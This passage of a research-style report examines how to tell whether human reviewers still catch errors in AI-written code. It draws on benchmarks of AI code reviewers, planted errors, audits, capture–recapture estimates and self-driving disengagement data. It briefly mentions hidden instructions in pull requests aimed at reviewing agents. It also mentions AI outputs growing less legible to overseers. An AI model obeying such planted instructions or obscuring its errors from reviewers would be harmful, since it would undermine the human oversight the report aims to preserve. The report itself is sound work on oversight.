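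Across the six strongest models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only about 8% of their steps ran code. In one task from the Selenium project, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked as intended.

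The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Each task had one known bug, but Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and Yang and colleagues did not check whether the other comments were right. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, which may be the ones AI reviewers are most likely to miss too.

### When the author and the reviewer are both AI

An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code. If both misunderstand how a library works, for example, the agent will write the bug and the reviewer will approve it. A person who sees a clean AI review may then check less carefully and make fewer corrections, although the code contains as many errors as before. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance on their reviewer a serious risk.

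OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as its coding agent, Codex. In tests on OpenAI's own code, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Shared blind spots would explain this, but the issues in Codex's code may instead have been harder to find. Testing reviewers built on unrelated models on the same code would help separate these explanations.

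In everyday use the difference was smaller. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's work. However, these percentages cover only the problems the reviewer mentioned. They could stay the same even if it missed every error it shared with Codex.

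Using several different models as reviewers may catch no more bugs than using one model several times. Yang and colleagues found that one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs on average. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews by three different models, one of them from Anthropic, raised it to 59.8%. The different models may have missed many of the same bugs, or the agent that combined the reviews may have discarded some good findings.

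### When AI corrects the work first

Like the automated check on dangerous commands, an AI reviewer can make human corrections rarer by dealing with errors before a person sees them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers often run the reviewer before they submit code, so many of the issues it catches never reach the public review record.

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect could be. The table assumes that authors fix every bug Claude Opus 5 identifies and that people would still catch all the bugs they caught originally.

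| Who reviews the 1,000 bugs | Corrected after AI review | Corrected by people | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| AI first, then people | 719 | 102 | 179 |
| AI only | 719 | 0 | 281 |

Adding the AI reviewer cuts human corrections by 80%, from 500 to 102, and missed bugs by 64%. People also catch a smaller share of the bugs that reach them, 36% instead of 50%, because the AI reviewer has already removed many of the ones they would have caught. The fall in human corrections accompanies a real improvement here, though the agent that writes the code has not improved.

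The second assumption is optimistic. Yang and colleagues also make it when they estimate that people and the best agent could together catch 82.1% of the bugs. But in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who were shown an AI review added little to it. If people caught only half as many of the remaining bugs, human corrections would fall further, from 102 to 51, and missed bugs would rise from 179 to 230. The drop in corrections would look like further progress even though the merged code contained more bugs.

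Adding AI corrections to the human ones would give a fuller count, but that total also depends on the reviewer's settings. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that a comment is worth making if its expected benefit is positive:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

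Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then report anything with at least a 21% chance of being a real bug. If the team instead counts each false alarm as 60 minutes lost, because false alarms lead developers to ignore the reviewer, the threshold rises to 54%. The reviewer will make fewer comments and authors will make fewer corrections, even though the code is no better.

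### Should people stop reviewing code?

If people add so little to an AI review, a company might reasonably ask why it still needs them. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, and those who wrote the code may wait a day or more for a response. Monperrus expects the problem to get worse as agents write more code, with tired reviewers approving whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. Monperrus would have a separate agent review the code, while people would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

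Monperrus presents no new data, but some of the evidence supports the argument. People miss many errors in agents' work, including 61% of the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. AI review is also cheap, at an average of about $3 per pull request for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark results fit Monperrus's prediction that people will have less and less to add, as Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 41% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, while Claude Opus 5 missed about 20%.

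Still, 20% is a substantial loss. In the table, removing the human reviewers increases the number of missed bugs from 179 to 281. People were also better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. These comparisons may overstate how well agents review code, because the pull requests date back as far as 2015 and people must have written many of them. If AI reviewers do worse on agents' code, as OpenAI's did in its tests, more bugs would get through in a company where agents write everything.

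Deciding which changes are routine may also be difficult. Monperrus counts bug fixes among the changes an agent can approve alone, but Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an agent catching a bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature, after adjusting for size and other differences. Asking agents to pass uncertain cases to a person would not have helped in the Selenium task, where every model endorsed the faulty code.

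Monperrus acknowledges that an AI author and reviewer may share blind spots, and suggests using specialised security reviewers and relying on agreement among several independent agents. Combining different models brings only small gains, so relying on agreement looks like a weak remedy, at least for ordinary bugs. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside a pull request, and Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this.

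People who review only the rare high-risk changes would also get less practice at reviewing and know the code less well, which no benchmark of single reviews can measure. Bainbridge described this problem in automated plants. Monperrus suggests pair programming and mentoring to pass on knowledge within a team, but nobody has tested whether these would keep reviewers skilled enough.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should write and review code without people only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. That seems right for now, though the limit may move quickly if agents keep improving at the rate they did in 2026. A company that goes further will record almost no human corrections, whatever the quality of its code.

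## How can planted errors show whether reviewers still catch mistakes?

If planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, the share that reviewers find is an estimate of their catch rate. A company can then work out roughly how many real errors its reviewers missed.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

As Schwaninger and Wales point out, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Many airports now do this with a technology called threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of about 1–4% of passengers' bags.

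A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was one of these planted images. If it was, the screener checks the scan again without it. A message also appears if the screener does not spot a planted image in time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the resulting scores reflect how well screeners find real weapons. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also used 1,184 covert tests from the same period, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items.

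Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the smuggled items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item, after adjusting for item type and test difficulty. This is good evidence that planted errors can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones.

The scores were less reliable as a measure of how many real weapons would get through. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items but a larger share of the planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was much less common for items inside a bag (8%) than for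 items among loose belongings in a tray.

Scores at the airport also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was required to replace only a small share of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. If a company's reviewers learned to recognise its planted errors, their scores could improve even while they caught fewer real errors.

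The results may also depend on who runs the test. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told the US Senate that the Transportation Security Administration had hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. At most of them, screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in local staff's tests. The agency did not yet know why, but the local results had probably made the screeners look better than they were. Some airports had also reported no planted-image results, including nearly 14% of all airports in 2013. A company would therefore be wise to have people outside the reviewing team plant the errors and check that no results are missing.

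### Planted bugs in software

Software engineers call the method error seeding. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM described it in a 1972 report. One member of a test team secretly adds a known number of bugs to a program, and the others find as many as they can. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, compares this to how biologists estimate the size of an animal population by releasing marked animals into it.

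In an example from the report, a program has 80 errors and someone adds 20 more. A tester finds 25 errors, six of them planted. The tester has caught 30% of the planted errors, so the 19 real ones should be about 30% of all the real errors, which gives an estimate of 63. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and if four had been, it would have been 105. With so few planted errors, chance can change the estimate considerably.

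*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind error seeding. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before the error made it fail. Both the planted errors and the programs' original errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which supports using planted errors to estimate the original ones.

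However, errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so a test with only a few planted errors could be misleading. A planted error also occasionally corrected an original one. The experiment measured how quickly errors showed up when a program ran, so the result may not apply to code review, where a bug that soon makes a program fail may still be hard for a reviewer to see.

### Estimating the missed errors

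The calculation for reviewers of AI work is the same:

real errors = real errors corrected ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose reviewers correct 60 real errors in a month and catch 60 of 100 planted ones. That suggests there were about 100 real errors and they missed about 40. If they instead catch only 30 of the planted errors, there were about 200 real errors and they missed about 140. The correction log shows 60 corrections in both cases, so nobody could distinguish them from the log alone.

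| Planted errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated missed errors | 95% interval for missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 100 | 40 | 27 to 60 |
| 30 of 100 | 200 | 140 | 92 to 214 |

The intervals in the table are wide because 100 planted errors is a small sample. Catching 60 of 100 is consistent with a true catch rate from roughly 50% to 69%. The intervals account only for chance in how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and would be wider if they also accounted for chance in how many real errors they caught.

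The formula also works only if all 60 corrections fixed real errors. If 15 were needless changes to correct work, the first estimate would drop from 100 real errors to 75. Someone therefore has to check the corrections before using them in the formula.

Detecting a large fall in the catch rate takes far fewer planted errors than detecting a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 42 planted errors in each period. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it needs about 390. If it plants errors in 3% of outputs, its reviewers would have to check about 13,000 outputs per period to reach that number. A large company could manage this, but a team that reviews 1,000 pull requests a month would need more than a year for each period.

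Scoring individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a first indication of who was better, if the images were hard enough. But they advise a higher standard when a score has consequences for the person, and meeting it took an average of 214 images per screener. Most companies would do better to use planted errors to judge the review process as a whole.

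### Are planted errors a fair test?

A planted error may be easier to catch than a real one. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and correct 60 real ones. If they caught real errors at the same rate, there were 100 and they missed 40. If they caught only 40% of the real errors, there were 150 and they missed 90. The Air Force report describes a similar problem, in which testers can find only the easier bugs and the estimate leaves out the harder ones.

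The result can depend almost entirely on which errors are planted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of several short functions. In one set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as how insurers divide an annual premium into days. Detection rates for individual bugs in this set ranged from 0% to 100%. Human reviewers may perform differently, but they too would need to know the convention.

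Airport tests vary just as much. ABC News reported that undercover teams in the United States got mock explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 of 70 tests, whereas the European screeners caught 79% of the items in theirs. The American teams tried to get past the whole checkpoint, including the body searches, so the two figures do not show that American screeners were worse at reading X-rays. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the planted errors.

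To make the test more realistic, a company can plant copies of real errors that reviewers missed and someone found later. McConnell (1997) advises planting errors in all parts of a product and at every level of severity, from crashes to cosmetic faults. Even a test that is too easy can show a trend in the share of errors reviewers catch, if its difficulty stays constant.

If an AI system improves, its remaining errors may become subtler, and a set of old planted errors will no longer represent them. Replacing the old errors with new ones fixes this but makes it harder to compare results from year to year. It therefore makes sense to use two sets, one fixed and one based on recent errors. If reviewers start catching fewer errors in the fixed set, they have probably become less attentive or less skilled. The recent set gives a better estimate of how many errors they are missing now.

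Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, as screeners apparently did. A planted bug might be the only line in a different style, or the same bug might turn up every few weeks. A company can use each error once and match its style to the surrounding code. It can also compare the catch rate for new errors with the rate for errors reviewers have seen before. If reviewers catch far more of the familiar ones, the overall score is too high.

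Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs contain a real error and the company plants errors in another 3%. Reviewers will then see errors four times as often and may look more carefully. For airports this is part of the purpose, and a company that plants errors all year gets the same benefit. But a company that plants them for only one month should not assume that the catch rate will stay as high afterwards. It should plant errors at the same rate in any two periods it wants to compare.

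Feedback can help reviewers too, but it can also make them complacent. Buser and colleagues note that if screeners encounter threats only as planted images, they may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. A code reviewer who has just found a planted bug might similarly assume the rest of the pull request is fine. It is safer to review the code again with the planted bug removed, as screeners do with the original scan, although this takes extra time.

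A reviewer can also score well by objecting to everything. The system at the European airport could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also stopped many bags for reasons such as too much liquid. A company should therefore record how often reviewers reject outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. If rejections of correct and faulty outputs rise together, the reviewers may only have become more suspicious.

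Finally, planted errors must never reach users. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a standard guide to software engineering that warns of the "obvious risk" of leaving them in the software. At airports, the weapon exists only on the screen, and the dangerous command in Anthropic's test never ran. A software team can take a similar precaution by planting bugs in a copy of the code that nobody can merge. The team shouldn't rely on reviewers to remove the bugs, because the test measures how many they miss.

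### Judging old and new work without knowing which is which

Planted errors in everyday work can show that the catch rate has changed, but not whether the reviewers or the outputs changed. To find out, a company can give the same reviewers a mix of old and new outputs on similar tasks without telling them which are which. Experts then determine which outputs were wrong.

A March 2026 METR study shows why such a comparison needs a fixed reference point. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written requests that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR did not tell them which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written requests.

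The maintainers may have caught faults in some of these requests, but many of the rejections seem to have been over details. They rated about 85% of the human-written requests as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. A high rejection rate can therefore partly reflect the reviewers' standards, which may be stricter than those of whoever first accepted the work.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written requests that passed the automated tests. Without the human-written requests for comparison, the AI-written ones would have looked considerably worse.

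The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human-written requests. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could be between about 54% and 80%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

The maintainers also could not run the projects' normal automated tests, and METR told them to ignore whether a request included proper tests. They may have recognised some of the human-written requests, since these were already part of the projects. The AI agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents could do.

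The study measured what maintainers accepted, so it doesn't show what share of errors they caught. But a company could repeat the design to check whether its reviewers' standards are changing. Suppose it randomly splits a set of old pull requests in half, and its reviewers accept 68% of one half this year and 85% of the other half next year. The old requests have not improved, so the reviewers must have become more lenient, unless the difference is due to chance. If they also accept more of the AI system's new work over the same period, at least part of that increase is probably due to leniency.

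Even when the source is hidden, a reviewer may recognise the new system from how it writes comments or organises code. Rewriting every output in the same style would hide these habits, but it could also remove the differences that make one version harder to follow than the other, so it is better to remove only names and labels.

### Testing legibility separately

Even a blind comparison of old and new outputs does not isolate the effect of legibility, because the two systems may make different kinds of errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the model made the errors itself, so its errors after RLHF may have been subtler in themselves as well as harder to see in the surrounding text.

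A better test would put the same error into correct work from both systems. A company could take 40 programming tasks that both the old and new systems have solved correctly. For each task, an expert would add the same error to both solutions, such as charging for delivery on an order that qualifies for free delivery. The expert would then run both programs to confirm that they fail on the same inputs.

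For each task, half the reviewers would get the old version and half the new one, so that no reviewer could use an error found in one version to find it in the other. They would see the tasks in random order and have the same time limit, perhaps ten minutes. Some outputs would contain no error, to measure false corrections. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the old-style outputs and 45% of those in the new-style ones, the new outputs would be less legible to them.

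Twenty reviewers each judging 20 faulty outputs would give 200 judgements of each style. This would give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 60% to 46%, but smaller falls could easily go unnoticed. The 80% figure is optimistic because it treats the judgements as independent, whereas some errors will be harder than others for everyone. Using many different errors is therefore better than showing a few to a large number of people.

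The time limit matters because reviewers might otherwise make up for confusing outputs by spending longer on them, and in everyday work they may not have that time. A company could repeat the test with a longer limit. If the difference disappears, reviewers can still judge the new outputs but need more time.

Similar comparisons can test the other explanations for a lower catch rate.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a lower catch rate would suggest |
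|---|---|---|
| New-style outputs with old-style outputs | Reviewers, errors and time | The new outputs are less legible |
| Everyday work with a session in which reviewers expect errors | Reviewers, kind of output and difficulty of errors | Reviewers pay less attention in everyday work |
| A test session this year with one last year | Reviewers, kind of output, difficulty of errors and time | Reviewers have lost skill |
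| A short time limit with a long one | Reviewers, kind of output and difficulty of errors | Reviewers have too little time |

None of these comparisons is perfect. People who expect errors may become more suspicious as well as more attentive, so the second comparison also needs correct outputs. A drop in the third could mean that reviewers took the later session less seriously. But a company that ran all four could judge much better whether to change the AI system, train its reviewers or give them less to review.

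### Asking reviewers what the code will do

The company could also test directly whether reviewers understand the work they approve. After someone accepts a change, it could ask them to predict what the code will do with a new input. For a function that calculates delivery charges, it might ask what a customer pays for delivery on an order of exactly £50. Running the code gives the correct answer.

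The main advantage of asking reviewers questions about an output is that the output doesn't need to contain an error. A company that plants errors in 3% of outputs can measure the catch rate only on those outputs, but it could ask a question about any output. It also wouldn't have to remove a planted bug afterwards. If reviewers answered 80% of such questions correctly for the old system's code and 55% for the new system's, on similar tasks and with the same reading time, that would be a warning that they were approving work they did not understand.

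The questions would have to be occasional and unpredictable, because reviewers who always expected one would read more carefully than usual. Reviewers would also have to answer without running the code or asking an AI model. Otherwise, the test would measure whether they could find the answer, which is useful but doesn't show that they understood the code when they approved it.

A reviewer can also understand what code does without knowing what it should do. They might correctly predict that the customer will pay £4.95 for delivery but not know that delivery should be free for orders of £50 or more. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the group that was better at predicting the model's output was worse at correcting its large mistakes. A company that used only prediction questions could therefore conclude that its reviewers were doing well when they were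 catching fewer errors.

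## How can errors that nobody planted be estimated?

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant, but an AI system may make other kinds. A company can estimate how many of these its reviewers miss by rechecking accepted work, comparing what separate reviewers find, or tracking what goes wrong after release.

### Random audits

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers corrected 60 and accepted 940. If an auditor thoroughly rechecks a random 100 of the 940 and finds 15 wrong, then probably about 15% of the accepted outputs, or 140, are wrong. If the auditor finds only four wrong, reviewers probably missed about 40. Assuming all 60 corrections fixed real errors, the reviewers caught about 30% of the errors in the first case and 60% in the second.

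The sample has to be random, because rechecking only suspicious work introduces verification bias, and it has to be large enough. If an auditor finds 15 errors in 100 outputs, the 95% interval for missed errors among the 940 accepted outputs runs from about 87 to 219. If the auditor finds four, it runs from about 15 to 92. An audit of 100 outputs can therefore usually tell these two cases apart, but detecting smaller changes requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80 missed errors to 40, the company would have to audit about 480 accepted outputs in each period. Even if an auditor finds no errors in 100 outputs, the 940 could still contain nearly 30.

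*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity for a similar situation, in which a company reviews some of an AI model's answers and releases the rest unreviewed. If corrected outputs take the place of reviewed ones, and there are no false corrections, it becomes:

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = error rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − correction rate)

For a given error rate and correction rate, the catch rate determines the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and vice versa. A company that reports improvements in both the catch rate and this share is therefore reporting the same finding in two ways.

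### What an auditor needs

An audit is only useful if the auditor can find errors that the first reviewer missed. An auditor who spends an hour on a pull request that the reviewer read in ten minutes has time to run the code on unusual inputs and ask whoever requested the feature what it should do. For some code, the auditor can also use formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right.

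The auditor should also work independently, without seeing the first reviewer's comments or the agent's own account of its work. Tests written by an AI model may not be independent enough. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which the expected results in such tests tended to match what a program does, even when its developers had intended something else, so faulty code can pass them.

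Careful auditors may disagree about what counts as an error. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The researchers then checked the list for mistakes, such as entries that were not really bugs. In a sample of 100 entries, an AI agent rejected 17, and the researchers, who had not seen its verdicts, rejected 12. Only six entries were rejected by both, so the two audits agreed little more often than chance would predict.

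Agreement was much higher when AI judges had to demonstrate the bug. Paina and colleagues also had AI models search the snapshots for bugs, and asked a panel of AI judges to confirm each finding by making the program fail on realistic input. The researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 for which both reached a verdict. The two tasks differed, but a reproducible failure leaves less room for opinion.

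The panel or the researchers could not decide on the other 49 findings. An audit should record such cases separately. Suppose an auditor finds four wrong outputs in a sample of 100 accepted ones and cannot judge another 20. Before allowing for chance, between 4% and 24% of all accepted outputs could then be wrong, or about 38 to 226 missed errors. Counting the 20 as correct would give the lowest figure and hide the fact that the auditor could not judge them.

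The result is worse if the auditor wrongly thinks they can follow the work. An auditor who notices only half of the 15 errors in the sample will estimate about 70 missed errors instead of 140. When outputs become less legible to both reviewers and auditors, corrections and audit findings will fall together, just as they would if the system had improved. A company can check for this by planting errors in the audit sample too. More time and better tools may not be enough for auditors to assess the research tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, which people systematically misjudge.

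### Comparing two reviewers

Capture–recapture, which also comes from counting animals, estimates the number of unfound errors from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose two people review the same program separately. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If they found half of all the errors too, there are 60 in total:

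total errors = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about ten remain. The calculation requires a record of which errors each person found, because totals alone do not show the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method works on a single item, such as one program, whereas estimating a defect rate without the overlap requires data from several items.

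The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the program has 100 errors, of which 40 depend on a rule that neither reviewer knows. Among the other 60, the reviewers find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 60, so the team expects ten undiscovered errors when there are 50.

AI reviewers may be especially prone to this problem. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on the same projects. Even among bugs of the same type, the runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A team that used two runs of this model as its reviewers would see a large overlap and could wrongly conclude that few bugs remained.

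Pairing people with AI can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In *PROBE*, GPT-5.6 Luna reported an average of 2,774 possible bugs per run at its medium setting and found 7.6% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed. If it had found 7.6% of all bugs, the total would be about 36,000. But Paina and colleagues estimate that the maintainers would fix only 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs in these snapshots within ten years. Some of the gap may be real bugs that nobody considers worth fixing. The agents also tended to find bugs such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some supported inputs. When reviewers look for different things, their findings overlap less, which raises the estimate.

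The same difficulty arises outside software. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. Their reviews therefore complement each other, but they overlap too little to be well suited to capture–recapture.

False alarms inflate the estimate too, because two reviewers rarely raise the same one. The two audits of the *PROBE* list rejected 17 and 12 entries, with six in common, so the formula would give an estimate of 34 bad entries out of 100. If some of the rejections were mistakes, the real number is probably lower. As with planted errors, someone should confirm each reported error before applying the formula.

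Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on inspections, in which several people search the same document or code for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) reports that the method needed at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates. With that many, it was more accurate than curve fitting, which predicts the total from how the defects already found are distributed. Most pull requests have fewer than four reviewers, so a team could probably use the method only on a small sample of them.

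More elaborate versions relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) divides them by whether they allow some bugs to be harder to find than others and some reviewers to be better than others. It cites a systematic review in which the three most effective estimators each allowed for one of these differences, but not both. One of them, devised by the statistician Anne Chao, uses the errors that only one or two reviewers found:

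total errors = errors found + (errors found by one reviewer)² ÷ (2 × errors found by exactly two)

If four reviewers find 50 errors, of which 20 were found by only one reviewer and 10 by exactly two, the estimated total is 50 + 20² ÷ (2 × 10), or 70. This estimate helps when some errors are hard but possible to find. No version of this method can count errors that every reviewer is certain to miss, because those errors don't affect the data.

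### What happens after release

Some missed errors are found later, when users report bugs, developers revert a merged change, or someone investigates a system failure. These discoveries do not depend on the first reviewer having noticed anything, so they are a useful check on the correction rate.

Errors that nobody planted can take a long time to appear. Maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs in 18 months, which Paina and colleagues estimate is only about 26–34% of the number they will fix within ten years. The ten-year figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from a fitted curve. Defects in recent work have had less time to be found, so a fair comparison of two periods would count only those found within a fixed time after each release, such as 90 days.

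Many errors never appear in these records. The panel of judges confirmed most of the bugs that the agents found, but Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would still be unfixed after a decade.

Bug reports contain some information about undiscovered bugs. If most of the bugs that users run into are new, rather than the same few recurring, there are probably many more that they are likely to meet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the chance that the next bug a user meets will be a new one by dividing the number of bugs that have come up exactly once by the total number of encounters. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true figure of 27.7%. But individual estimates were at least as high as the true figure only 53%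 of the time, so a company should not treat one as a safe upper limit. Real records are also less suitable than simulated ones, because a bug report doesn't show how many people met the bug.

The number of recorded failures depends on how hard anyone looks, as with the blood clots in patients with head injuries. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined blood clots after surgery, a complication that American hospitals' quality scores took into account. According to HealthDay, the data covered 954,926 patient discharges from 2,786 hospitals. Hospitals that used more imaging to look for clots recorded more of them. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often, yet had higher recorded clot rates, even after adjustment for patients' risk.

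Poor adjustment for how ill the patients were might have explained this result. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates based on clinical data* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) therefore used clinical records and a more detailed adjustment. Imaging was still the dominant influence on recorded clot rates, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with them.

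In the same way, a software company that improves its monitoring or starts paying outsiders to report bugs will record more failures even if its software is no worse. If it cuts back on monitoring while reviewers are also becoming less attentive, corrections and recorded failures will fall together, and both declines will look like progress. This bias has less effect on counts of failures that are hard to overlook, such as outages or deleted databases.

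### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of a human-correction rate. From 2014, California required companies testing them on public roads to report each year how many miles the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". This usually meant that a safety driver took over because the technology had failed or the driver judged it unsafe to continue.

Companies and the public treated the figures as a measure of progress. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, from 0.18 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, while its test mileage in the state had more than tripled. The company wrote that the lower rate showed its cars were handling a wide variety of situations better. It also said that disengagements would occur as it entered new territory and were useful because they exposed problems to solve.

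A year later, Waymo's figures had improved again, to one disengagement per 13,219 miles. But Claims Journal (2020) reported that the company now argued the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of its rival Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Cruise's rate had more than halved that year, so neither company was simply making excuses for a bad result. Still, both had an interest in being judged by measures they chose themselves, and one transportation lawyer found some of the objections disingenuous.

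Several of the objections correspond to terms in the correction-rate formula. According to 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, safety drivers were told to take over whenever they had a concern, and often there was no real problem, which made those takeovers false corrections. Vogt also gave the example of drivers who took over as a courtesy to other road users. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) raises the concern that drivers may disengage less often as they come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. Such trust would lower the catch rate, or the share of noticed problems that drivers act on.

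The driving tasks also varied. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder than on quiet suburban roads. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports Vogt's view that the metric was pushing companies to test in easier places. Tesla reported no disengagements for 2019, but its report covered only a single journey of 12 miles.

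Measuring the rate could change what drivers did. Chris Urmson, chief executive of Aurora, another developer, told Claims Journal that the metric created an odd incentive by pressuring drivers as they decided what to do. A driver who hesitates to take over because the takeover will count against the company may lower the correction rate and make the test more dangerous.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had always said that the disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies, but people used them to judge companies anyway. When Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the figures to argue against a robotaxi service that Nuro was planning with Uber. The decline could mean that the cars had got worse, that Nuro was testing them on harder roads, or that its drivers had become more cautious.

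In April 2026 the DMV dropped the reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. The new rules require companies to report:

- crashes, whether the company is testing its cars or running a commercial service
- takeovers by a test driver in response to a malfunction or a loss of performance that stops the system driving reliably
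- cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour
- miles travelled

The California DMV defines hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car's instruments can record this whether or not anyone noticed a problem. Counting a takeover still depends on the driver noticing a failure, and now also on the company deciding that the failure was the reason for the takeover. The narrower definition of takeovers should remove many false corrections, but it can't reveal the errors that drivers missed.

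According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies also did not have to file the old reports for commercial services. In 2019, Cruise reported 12,221 miles per disengagement, close to Waymo's figure. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Nobody could have foreseen the crash from the disengagement rates, though one crash does not establish that Cruise's cars were less safe than Waymo's.

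### Crashes per mile

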